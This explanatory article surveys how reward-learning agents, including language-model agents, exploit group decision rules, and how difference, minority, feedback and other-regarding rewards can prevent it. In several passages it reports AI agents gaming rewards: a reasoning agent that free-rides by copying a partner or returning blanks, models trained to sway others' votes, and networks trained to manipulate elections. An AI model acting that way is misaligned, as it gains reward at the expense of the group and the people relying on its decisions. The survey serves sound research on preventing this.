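# Changing rewards, voting rules and limits to stop learning agents exploiting group decisions

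## Group decisions, learning agents and the forms of exploitation

Groups often make decisions by combining their members' inputs. A committee counts votes, a shop averages customer ratings, a market turns bids into a price, and neighbours pay into a shared fund. Some members may be computer programs that learn by adjusting their behaviour to increase a numerical reward. A learning agent can find a weakness in how the group combines inputs, for example that an exaggerated rating moves an average further than an honest one, and it will keep using that weakness as long as the reward rises. This is collective exploitation, which is behaviour by one or more agents that gains reward from a group decision rule while making the group or outsiders worse off.

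Most of the theorems relevant to this problem come from social choice theory, and most of the experiments come from multi-agent reinforcement learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of collective decisions to Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a much younger field that examines what happens when several programs learn from reward in a shared environment.

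### Learning from reward

A learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) divide this set-up into four parts: the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action; the reward, which is the immediate feedback; a value function, which estimates future reward; and the environment.

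Q-learning, a widely used method, makes the mechanics visible. The agent keeps a table with an estimate for every action in every situation. Usually it takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it picks one at random, so that it keeps finding out what the alternatives would bring. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

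The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. For example, if an agent's current estimate is 4 and it receives a reward of 10, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0, the estimate rises to 4.6. If the same reward is repeated, the estimate approaches 10.

Reinforcement learning on language models uses different arithmetic but follows the same principle, making outputs that earned more reward more likely. What a model learns depends on what the reward measures. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), which used hidden-role games such as Avalon, agents learned to influence how other players voted when the reward explicitly measured that influence.

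When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, and each keeps changing. An estimate from a thousand rounds ago describes partners whose behavior has since changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it can occur even when the environment itself has not changed, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that it invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent methods. So even if every agent is improving by its own measure, the group may settle on a bad outcome or not settle at all.

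### Rules, rewards and welfare

An aggregation rule is a function f that takes the inputs x₁, …, xₙ of n agents and returns one outcome for the group, f(x₁, …, xₙ). The outcome can be a winning candidate, a mean rating, or the size of a fund together with each member's share. The inputs can be votes, preferences, judgments or welfare (List 2013, *Social choice theory*).

The choice of voting rule can change the winner even when everyone votes honestly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and three established rules pick three different winners. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and then elects A. Ranked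 pairs compares the options two at a time, drops the narrowest majority when the majorities form a cycle, and elects B.

Welfare here means the sum of the group members' rewards, unless the text names another measure. Training optimizes only each agent's own reward, so it improves welfare only when the two rise together. For example, rewarding language models for matching the majority can teach them to agree on a wrong answer. Individual reward and welfare always conflict in a social dilemma, because each agent gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate.

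### Four forms of exploitation

- Misreporting is giving a false vote, rating or preference in order to move the outcome in one's own favour. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a rater who thinks an answer deserves a 3, while two others think it deserves a 6, reports 0, and the average drops from 5 to 4.
- Free-riding is taking a share of a common benefit while leaving its cost to others, as when a neighbour uses the fund and pays nothing in.
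- Collusion is coordinated behaviour by several agents that profits them at the expense of others, with or without communication. In a three-player minority game, where a player wins by choosing the option nobody else chose, two players who stick to opposite options shut the third out, and *Achieving perfect coordination amongst agents in the co-action minority game* (2018) describes how such a pair can form without exchanging a word. Pricing agents that keep prices high together do the same to customers.
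- A majority can vote itself the minority's share. When three players divide a dollar by majority vote, any two can outvote the third and split its part, and in one case in *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) two players who can pay each other in secret leave the third with 0.

These forms of exploitation affect the total reward differently. If each rater's loss is the distance between the average and the rating they believe in, the false 0 brings the average one point closer to the manipulator's true rating and moves it one point further from each of the other two, so the three together lose a point. A majority that takes the dollar doesn't change the total, and the minority game has at most one winner a round, with or without collusion. Collusion and majority plunder can therefore leave the sum of rewards unchanged while someone loses everything, and a designer who watches only the sum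 will miss them.

### Six agents and a common pool

Free-riding is the easiest of the four to follow in numbers. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, set language-model agents a public goods game, the standard laboratory model of a shared fund. Without their additions (players could pay to punish one another, and an overseer eliminated the poorest) the game is short. Six agents hold 10 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among all six, whoever paid in. An agent's reward is

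(10 − its own contribution) + 1.5 × (sum of all contributions) ÷ 6

| Agents contributing all 10 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | – | 90 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 85 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 70 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 65 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 60 |

If all six contribute, each ends with 15 tokens. If one holds back, the pool of 50 grows to 75 and each of the six receives 12.5. The free-rider also has the 10 tokens it kept, so it ends with 22.5 while the other five end with 12.5. The group's total falls from 90 to 85. If nobody contributes, each ends with 10.

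A token in the pool becomes 1.5 tokens, but only a sixth of that, 0.25, returns to the agent that contributed it. Holding back 10 tokens therefore gains an agent 7.5 whatever the others do. The other five lose 2.5 each, or 12.5 in total, so the group is 5 tokens poorer. In general, as Zheng and colleagues show, contributing nothing is the dominant strategy whenever the multiplier divided by the number of players is below 1. The multiplier must also exceed 1, since otherwise the group has nothing to gain from pooling. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its version of the game.

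The bottom row of the table is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An agent that started contributing alone would drop from 10 tokens to 2.5. Every agent gets 5 more tokens in the top row, but that row is not an equilibrium, because any single agent would gain 7.5 tokens by departing from it.

Suppose six Q-learners play the game repeatedly, each choosing to contribute everything or nothing, with no memory of past rounds. All of them contribute at the start. Sooner or later one holds back in a random trial and gets 22.5 instead of 15. Its estimate for holding back rises until that becomes its usual choice. The others now get 12.5 when they contribute and 20 when they hold back in their own random trials. Both payoffs fall as more agents switch, but holding back still yields 7.5 more than contributing, so no agent has a reason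 to switch back. Once only three agents still contribute, those three get less than they would if nobody contributed.

Experiments broadly agree with the arithmetic. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) reports that populations of independent learners in a public goods game drift towards defection, although Q-learners settle at a defection probability of about 0.7, not 1. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Leibo and colleagues in which independent learners converged to defection even where mutual cooperation gave higher welfare. Language models start out more cooperative, but training can still push their rewards down to the level of greedy play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with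 ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player dilemmas, one of them a prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and its actions relabelled A and B, and the average reward fell to that level in all three.

However, agents that condition their choices on earlier rounds can lower a defector's later rewards, which the six learners above could not do. Zheng and colleagues also report that Q-learners do cooperate in the two-player prisoner's dilemma if they retain much of their past experience and give the future enough weight.

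The other concerns models that have not been trained on the game, which behave much less regularly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave seven agents 20 tokens a round and let them choose whether to join a group with fines and rewards. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), eight of eleven models started close to the human level of about half the endowment, but none finished where human groups do. The drift was found in agents trained on a reward, so we should not expect it from every model that is only prompted to play.

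### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

For votes, the matching question is whether some rule could make honesty always the best policy. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no acceptable rule does so under four conditions:

- at least three outcomes can win;
- no voter is a dictator, whose favourite wins whatever the others do;
- the rule is deterministic, so that the same ballots always give the same single winner;
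- voters may hold any ranking of the outcomes.

Every such rule has at least one combination of preferences in which some voter gets a better result by misreporting, so none of these rules is strategyproof.

*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives an example in which three voters choose among a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to the candidate whose letter comes first in the alphabet. Voter 1 puts a first, voter 2 puts b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If voter 3 votes honestly, the three candidates tie and a wins, which is her worst outcome. If she puts b first instead, b wins. Whether this harms the group depends on the other voters' preferences. If voter 1 ranks b second, voter 2 ranks a second, and a first choice counts for 2 points and a second choice for 1, the false ballot raises the group's total from 3 to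 4. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the voter's gain and the change in welfare separately in its test of strategic voting.

Relaxing any of the theorem's conditions may make it possible to prevent manipulation. With only two outcomes, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. If all preferences line up along one scale, such as tax rates from low to high, the group can pick the median voter's favourite and no single voter gains by misreporting. Using chance offers limited help. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that a strategyproof rule using chance must be a lottery over rules in each of which only one voter matters or only two outcomes can win.

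The theorem also doesn't establish how often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, or how hard it is to find a ballot that achieves this. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate small elections using partial information. The networks readily learned to exploit the Borda count but mostly failed against instant runoff, even though a manipulator with full information could benefit from manipulating either rule.

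Strategyproofness also concerns only a single voter acting alone, so a coalition can still manipulate a strategyproof rule. And a guarantee of honest ballots won't stop a majority from taking the minority's share of the dollar, because that majority is already voting sincerely.

### Where to intervene

A designer can intervene in four places, which the six-agent game illustrates. The designer can change the agent's own reward to pay each agent for what it adds, so that contributing 10 tokens earns it the 5 by which the group's total rises. The designer can tie the agents' rewards together, so that the 12.5 tokens the others lose when one agent free-rides also count against the free-rider. The designer can change the rule so that the pool pays each agent 1.5 tokens for every token it puts in, and no agent gains from the others' contributions. Or the designer can limit the permitted actions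 by requiring 10 tokens from everyone, whatever the reward for withholding them.

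## Rewarding each agent for what it adds to the group's decision

A selfish agent does the group no harm if its own reward rises and falls with the group's result. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call a system "factored" if this holds whenever one agent changes its behaviour and the others don't. A designer who can arrange this only has to change how each agent's reward is calculated, and can leave the agents selfish and the aggregation rule as it is.

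In a factored system, a learner that is better at raising its own reward is also better at raising the group's result, whereas under a badly chosen reward, a better learner finds more ways to profit at the group's expense.

Wolpert and Tumer had satellites, network routers and similar machines in mind. The designer of a learning agent chooses its goal, whereas a government that fines polluters has to work around what people already want. It is hard to choose the number to use as the agent's reward, and two obvious choices fail.

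### Paying for personal accuracy

Suppose five agents vote on whether a company's profit will rise. The answer depends on four independent clues, each equally likely to point up or down. The first clue counts twice and the others once, and profit rises if the weighted total is positive. Each agent can watch only one clue and votes the way it points. If two agents watch the first clue and one watches each of the others, the votes add up to the weighted total, so the majority is always right.

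Now the designer pays each agent for its own correct votes. The first clue is right seven times in eight, because it fails only when the other three all point the opposite way. Each weaker clue is right five times in eight, so the three agents that watch those clues earn more by switching to the first one. After they switch, all three are more accurate and no agent is less accurate, but the group's accuracy falls from 100% to 87.5%.

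Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, found the same collapse in a model with up to 10,000 clues. Their agents copied others who earned more, and when every correct vote earned the same fixed amount, almost all ended up watching the single most important clue. Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, observed a related tendency in human groups, where people paid for individual accuracy moved towards the group's mean.

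### Paying everyone the group's result

The other obvious choice is a team reward, which gives every agent the group's total and so is factored by definition. But in a large group, an agent can hardly tell how its own action affected that total.

In the public goods game with six agents, the total is 60 tokens plus half of whatever the agents contribute, so an agent that contributes all 10 of its tokens raises the total by 5. If each of the other five contributes everything or nothing at random, their choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 5.6 tokens, which is more than the agent's own effect. To estimate its effect with a typical error of half the effect's size, the agent needs about 10 rounds of contributing everything and 10 of contributing nothing. In a larger group, its effect is still 5 tokens, but the others' choices make the total vary more. With 101 agents,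 the standard deviation is 25 tokens and the agent needs about 200 rounds of each choice. With 1,001 agents, it needs about 2,000 of each.

Wolpert and Tumer call a reward's signal-to-noise ratio its "learnability", meaning how much the reward changes because of the agent's own behaviour compared with everyone else's. When an agent needs many rounds to learn from a noisy reward, non-stationarity makes learning harder still, because the other agents can change their behaviour during those rounds.

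### The difference reward

The difference reward keeps the good property of the team reward and removes most of the noise. For agent i it is

D_i = G(all) − G(all without i)

where G(all) is the group's result and G(all without i) is the same result recalculated with agent i's action removed, or replaced by a fixed default, and everyone else's action left as it was. Wolpert and Tumer's group named it the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

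In the public goods game the natural default is to contribute nothing. Everyone else's contributions appear in both terms and cancel, which leaves

D_i = 0.5 × agent i's own contribution

The agent earns 0.5 for each token it puts in the pool, so contributing all ten earns it 5 and contributing none earns it nothing. It can learn this by trying each choice for one round, whether the group has six members or a thousand. Contributing everything is now the dominant strategy, and the group reaches its maximum of 90 tokens.

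This works only if the difference reward replaces the original payoff. If the designer adds it to that payoff as a bonus, an agent that holds back loses the bonus of 5 but gains 7.5 tokens from the game, so it comes out 2.5 ahead.

The same argument applies to other games. Agent i's action has no effect on G(all without i), so when the agent changes its action, D_i and G change by the same amount. If agents change their actions one at a time, each raising its own reward, the group's result rises at every step. With a finite number of possible actions, this process must end at a Nash equilibrium, where no single agent can improve the group's result by changing its own action.

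That equilibrium may not be the best outcome. Suppose two agents can open a gate only by pushing together. Opening it adds 10 to the group's reward, and each agent that pushes subtracts 1. When neither is pushing, an agent that starts alone gets a difference reward of −1, so neither starts, even though pushing together would bring the group 8.

### The bar experiments of 1999

The early tests of the difference reward used a version of Brian Arthur's bar problem, in which a bar is pleasant only if neither too few nor too many people come. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) had 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to attend every week. A night with x guests produced a total enjoyment of x × e^(−x/6), which peaks at six guests. Total enjoyment for the week would therefore be highest with 42 guests, a quarter of the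 number of agents.

The agents learned much like the Q-learners in the public goods game, keeping one estimate for each night and exploring less over time. The experimenters gave all the agents one of three rewards and kept the learning method the same. The table shows a typical outcome after 2,000 weeks when all nights counted equally.

| Reward | What each agent received | Attendance | Total enjoyment per week |
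|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | Its night's enjoyment divided by the number of guests | Spread evenly over the week | 3.25 |
| Team reward | The enjoyment of all seven nights | In between | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Its night's enjoyment minus what it would have been without that agent | 6 guests on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

An equal share of the enjoyment on a night with x guests is e^(−x/6), which is always positive and highest on the emptiest night. The agents therefore spread out until every night was overcrowded, with about 24 guests. Under the difference reward, a seventh guest on a night of six lowers that night's total enjoyment by about 0.03 and so gets a negative reward. An extra guest on a badly overcrowded night changes almost nothing and gets a reward of about zero. The surplus agents therefore stayed together on one overcrowded night and kept away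 from the other six. This gives the highest possible total enjoyment, but 132 of the 168 agents get almost none of it.

The team reward eventually reached the best total, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In a second version, where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, four to five times as long as the difference reward. The experimenters also varied the number of agents in this version and compared results at week 2,000. The team reward did well in small groups and worse as they grew, the difference reward's results hardly changed with group size, and equal shares did badly at every size.

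These were simple learners in an artificial setting where the designers knew the formula for enjoyment. An agent could calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night alone, but it needed the attendance on all seven nights to calculate the team reward.

### Minority rewards

The difference reward replaces a noisy signal, but it is less informative when a majority vote decides a yes-or-no question. If the group scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, removing one vote usually doesn't change the score. With 101 agents voting at random, an agent's vote decides the outcome only when the other 100 tie, which happens in about 8% of rounds. In all other rounds, its difference reward is zero.

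Mann and Helbing proposed a reward that doesn't require the agent to be pivotal. They compared three ways of paying for a correct vote, where z is the proportion of agents who also vote correctly:

- fixed rewards: every correct vote earns 1;
- market rewards: a correct vote earns 1/z, so that the correct voters split a fixed pot, much as in a prediction market;
- minority rewards: a correct vote earns 1 if z is below one half, and otherwise nothing.

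In the five-agent example, suppose everyone watches the first clue and then one agent switches to the second. Once in eight rounds the first clue is wrong, and the agent that switched gets a reward because it is the only one to vote correctly. The other four never get a reward, because whenever they are right they are in the majority. Agents can therefore now gain by watching a neglected clue. Once they have spread across the clues in the right proportions, the majority is always right and no agent gets a reward. Even so, no single agent can gain by switching, because any switch that made the majority wrong would also make that agent vote incorrectly.

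Mann and Helbing ran the comparison on problems with 3 to 10,000 clues. Market rewards made the group more accurate than fixed rewards did, but accuracy fell as the number of clues grew, to about 65% with 10,000. Spreading the agents evenly over all clues gave about 80%. Minority rewards kept accuracy close to 100%. The group ended up dividing its attention the same way whether the agents began evenly spread or with half of them on the most important clue.

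The difference comes from which clues the agents watched. Under market rewards, agents essentially ignored 90% of the clues, because they still earned something for being right along with the crowd. Minority rewards drew agents to every clue in proportion to its importance. However, the near-perfect accuracy requires far more agents than clues.

Mann's later paper, *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022), studies agents that vote in turn and can see earlier votes. It shows that smaller rewards for choices that are already popular can restore the accuracy implied by Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns majorities of independent voters, although each individual becomes somewhat less accurate on average. Rewards must still depend on being right, since otherwise agents would do best by stating any opinion that nobody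 else holds.

### The feedback reward

Minority rewards suit yes-or-no votes. Guocheng Wang, Qi Su, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin covered numerical predictions in *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*, published in 2025, with what they call feedback. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, give the formula:

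reward = own opinion × (truth − group's prediction)

Suppose three agents predict how far tomorrow's temperature will be from the seasonal average, and the group's prediction is the mean of their opinions. They say +9, +3 and −3 degrees, so the group predicts +3. The true figure is +6, so the group's error is +3. The table compares feedback with two other rewards. The first rewards personal accuracy and equals minus the agent's squared error. The second is the difference reward, where the group's result is minus its squared error and a missing opinion counts as zero.

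| Opinion | Personal accuracy | Feedback | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 | −9 | 27 | 27 |
| +3 | −9 | 9 | 7 |
| −3 | −81 | −9 | −5 |

The first two agents are equally far from the truth, so they get the same reward for personal accuracy. But the group's prediction was too low, and the agent that said +9 raised it more, so feedback gives that agent three times as much reward as the other. If the group's prediction had been too high, the same agent would have lost the most.

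The last two columns rank the agents in the same order because the difference reward here equals (2/n) × feedback + (own opinion/n)², where n is the number of agents. As the group grows, the second term becomes negligible and the difference reward becomes proportional to feedback. Feedback is also much easier to administer, since the designer announces one number to everybody, the group's error, and each agent multiplies it by its own opinion.

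Over many rounds, feedback corrects how much attention each clue gets. If the group gives a clue too little weight, the group's errors tend to have the same sign as the clue, and agents that follow it earn more. If the group gives it too much weight, those agents lose. The rewards even out only when the group's errors are uncorrelated with every clue, the condition that defines ordinary linear regression. Wang and colleagues describe the population as carrying out a linear regression with no central planner.

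For yes-or-no votes, with opinions and truth both written as +1 or −1, feedback comes close to a minority reward. It is zero when the group is right. When the group is wrong, it is +2 for each agent that voted correctly and −2 for each that didn't. Wang and colleagues prove that, for problems in which the clues simply add up, the group's error, weighted by the margin of the vote, keeps falling as agents imitate those with higher rewards, until all strategies earn the same reward. In their simulations the group came close to perfect accuracy with 10, 50 and 100 clues. Where clues interact, feedback in a single majority vote did no better than guessing, and the researchers turned to layered votes that reward only pivotal opinions.

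### What the designer has to know

All of these rewards need a measure of how well the group did. Mann and Helbing restrict their model to questions whose answers become known later, such as whether national output will rise, and exclude matters of taste and voters' preferences. This restriction still allows many useful applications, including forecasts, many scientific questions, and mathematical or programming tasks that a computer can check, but it excludes most elections. When a group votes on what its members want, G is the sum of their satisfaction, and the designer can usually learn G only by asking the members, who may misreport how satisfied they are.

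Wolpert and Tumer reply that the designer of a machine sets its reward directly and so doesn't need auctions or other devices to elicit honest answers. This argument works for agents that a single designer builds and trains, but not for agents that belong to somebody else and have their own aims.

The difference reward also needs a counterfactual, the result without agent i. This can be simple to calculate, as in the bar, where the designer subtracted one guest and applied the formula again. But the calculation holds all the other agents' actions fixed, so it can be badly wrong if those actions depend on agent i. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer deliberately built such a case in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Each "leader" had two "followers" that had to attend on the same night as the leader, so removing only the leader described a situation that could never occur.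 They chose payoffs to exploit this, and agents that pursued their difference rewards made the group's result worse over time.

The remedy was to treat each leader and its two followers as one unit and remove them together. The program could find these units itself. At week 500 it grouped the agents whose attendance was most closely correlated, and performance jumped to the optimum. A designer therefore has to know which agents react to which others, or have enough data to estimate it.

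Another objection is that the payments may not add up to the group's gain. When both agents push the gate open, the group gains 8. Each agent's difference reward is 9, because without that agent the group would have lost 1 on the other's wasted push. The designer therefore owes 18 in total. But when five agents vote unanimously for the right decision, no single agent is pivotal, so the designer owes them nothing.

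Overspending on rewards doesn't matter inside a training program, because the reward is a number and nobody has to fund it. Mann and Helbing rescale the rewards so that the average reward is always 1, which leaves the relative rewards and the final division of attention unchanged. Overspending matters more when the rewards are real money and the agents have separate owners. A fixed entry fee could recover the average overspend without changing any agent's best choice, but the budget would still not balance in every round, and some owners might decline to pay the fee.

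### Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

Free-riding under a team reward has also appeared in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, an earlier method that trains one agent to plan and another to carry out the reasoning. Both agents receive the same reward for the final answer. The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding its message and checking how much the next message changed. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less than the planner and often copied the planner's text or returned a blank. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

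The shared reward was only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues also found that the training formula divides by the number of turns, which favours short exchanges and therefore agents that say little. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They then added credit for influencing the next message and a reward for well-judged restarts, and accuracy reached 78.4%. Influence is a weaker test than the difference reward, because a misleading message can influence another agent as much as a helpful one. Training therefore still relies on the reward for the final answer to favour helpful messages over misleading ones.

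*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the difference reward itself. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers the problem once without the Thinker. The Thinker's basic credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of the solo answer, so the Thinker earns no basic credit on a problem the Solver would have solved anyway. The Solver gets a different reward, because without the Solver there would be no answer to score.

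According to their theory, subtracting the solo score doesn't change the average direction of learning, as long as the solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. It reduces the noise only if the solo score is a good enough baseline for the joint score. This fits the bar experiments, where the team reward and the difference reward led to the same optimum at very different speeds.

The measured gains are small and uneven. Li and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and on MATH500 the models scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher with the counterfactual reward than with the shared reward. On AMC23, a competition test where each problem is worth 2.5 points, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. When trained with another algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 under the counterfactual reward and 87.0% under the shared reward.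 The counterfactual runs also used extra computation to score the solo answers, and the comparison doesn't correct for that. Training longer on the shared reward might have produced some of the gain.

In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several regional agents pass their findings to one that writes the final report. The researchers tried rewarding each regional agent for the difference its findings made, but concluded that the shared reward was enough. They note that this difference partly measures how well the report-writing agent handles missing findings, which it never faces in normal use.

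One way round this is to replace a message instead of deleting it, so that the other agents always have a plausible message to work from. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method called C3 that samples several alternatives for one agent's turn in the same context and lets the team continue from each to the final reward.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* applies a similar idea to agents that must decide whether to look something up before reporting to a colleague.

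CREDIT, the method in this 2026 paper, sets up situations that look identical to the agent but differ in some hidden fact. It replays the full sequence of looking up, reporting and using the information, once with the query and once without, and credits the query with the difference minus the query's cost. The results then guide changes to the agents' prompts.

Replaying takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, found that only one method in its collection, C3, estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages, and notes that the computation needed grows with the length of the exchange and the number of messages. If a team exchanges ten messages and the designer tests three alternatives to each, the team has to finish the task 30 more times to assign credit for a single attempt.

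## Giving agents a stake in one another's rewards

In the public goods game with six agents, an agent that withholds its contribution gains 7.5 tokens, while the other five lose 12.5 in total. If its reward also included more than 60% of the others' gains and losses, withholding would lower its reward overall, and it would learn to contribute.

Giving each agent a partial stake in the others' rewards can be enough to stop it exploiting group decisions. Unlike the difference reward, this method needs no counterfactual. It needs only the rewards the agents actually receive, measured in a unit that means the same for all of them.

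A designer who trains all the agents can make each agent's reward depend partly on the others' rewards. If the agents belong to different owners, each owner will want an agent that serves that owner's interests. The stake then has to come from binding agreements in which selfish agents promise one another part of what they earn.

### Inequity aversion

One way to write in a concern for others is to penalise unequal rewards. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this in 1999 as a model of human behaviour, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents:

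U_i = r_i − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is agent i's own reward, and each sum runs over the other n − 1 agents. The penalty weighted by α applies when others earn more than agent i, and the one weighted by β applies when they earn less. Hughes and colleagues describe these penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

Suppose the six agents in the public goods game have a guilt weight β of 0.8 and no envy. A lone free-rider ends with 22.5 tokens, 10 more than each of the others. Its guilt penalty of 8 reduces its reward to 14.5, less than the 15 it would have received by contributing. Full contribution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as it is for any β above 0.75.

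The equilibrium is fragile, though. If one agent without guilt free-rides, a second agent that joins it gets 20 tokens and is ahead of only four others. After a penalty of 6.4, it has 13.6, more than the 12.5 it would get by contributing.

In games that last many steps, agents earn their rewards at different moments, so comparing rewards step by step would give an agent little information. Hughes and colleagues therefore kept a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade, and based the penalties on the gaps between these totals.

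### The Cleanup and Harvest games

Hughes and colleagues tested inequity aversion in two games that later researchers have often reused. Five agents move around a grid and receive a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. They can also fine one another, which lowers the reward of the agent imposing the fine by 1 and that of its target by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow only while the water supply is clean enough. Waste builds up over time, and each episode starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. Agents get no reward for cleaning itself and have to leave the apples to do it, but everyone can eat the apples that grow as a result. Cleanup is a public goods problem like the common pool, except that agents have to learn how to contribute as well as whether to.

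In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. At each step, a spot with three or more apples close by has a 5% chance of growing a new one. With one apple close by the chance is 0.5%, and with none it is zero. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but if they all do, they strip the field and nothing grows back until the next episode.

Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste and the group earned far more. An agent that was ahead could reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because the resulting apples went to others. Envy didn't help, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

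In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. The envious agent fined others that ate apples too fast, which narrowed the gap between their rewards and its own and taught them to eat more slowly. The apples lasted longer, but the fines cancelled much of the benefit.

Both penalties worked largely because they arrived early. The damage from overeating or neglected cleaning appears much later, so a learner has trouble connecting it to its cause, whereas a gap in rewards appears almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

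### Combining altruism with fairness

Inequity aversion gives an agent no reason to raise the others' rewards once they have caught up with its own. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore combined a direct interest in the other agent's reward with a preference for equality. For two agents, the formula is

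u = (w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight w sets how selfish the agent is. If ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and the further ρ falls below 1, the more the formula penalizes inequality. For example, with w = 0.3, an even split of 10 each is worth 10 at any ρ. If the agent gets 20 and the other gets nothing, the result is worth 6 when ρ is 1 but only about 0.05 when ρ is 0.2. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to the rewards each agent went on to collect, whereas Hughes and colleagues had used past rewards.

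One study compared four kinds of reward in a two-agent version of Cleanup in which attempts to clean failed half the time, training agents ten times with each.

| Reward | Total reward per step | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |
| Team reward | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |

Under the team reward, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The agents with combined preferences shared the cleaning. They spent only slightly more time on it in total, but got about 60% more reward per unit of cleaning. When cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in 6 of the 10 runs.

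The combined preferences also scored highest in Harvest, at 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for the team reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion. But that comparison used a single random seed, so luck could account for some of the differences. Wei and colleagues also tuned w and ρ separately for each game, and a designer with a new game would have to do the same.

### Taking turns in an energy market

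Some dilemmas already have a good equilibrium, and the difficulty is getting learners to find it. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study consumers who let software decide when to run their appliances. In their example, two consumers each need 5 kW for 10 hours and prefer the same starting time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour if one appliance is running and $10 if both are.

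If both consumers start at the preferred time, each pays $500, for a total of $1,000. If one waits 10 hours, each pays $250 for electricity and the one that waits also bears $300 of inconvenience, so the total falls to $800. But waiting leaves that consumer $50 worse off, so neither waits.

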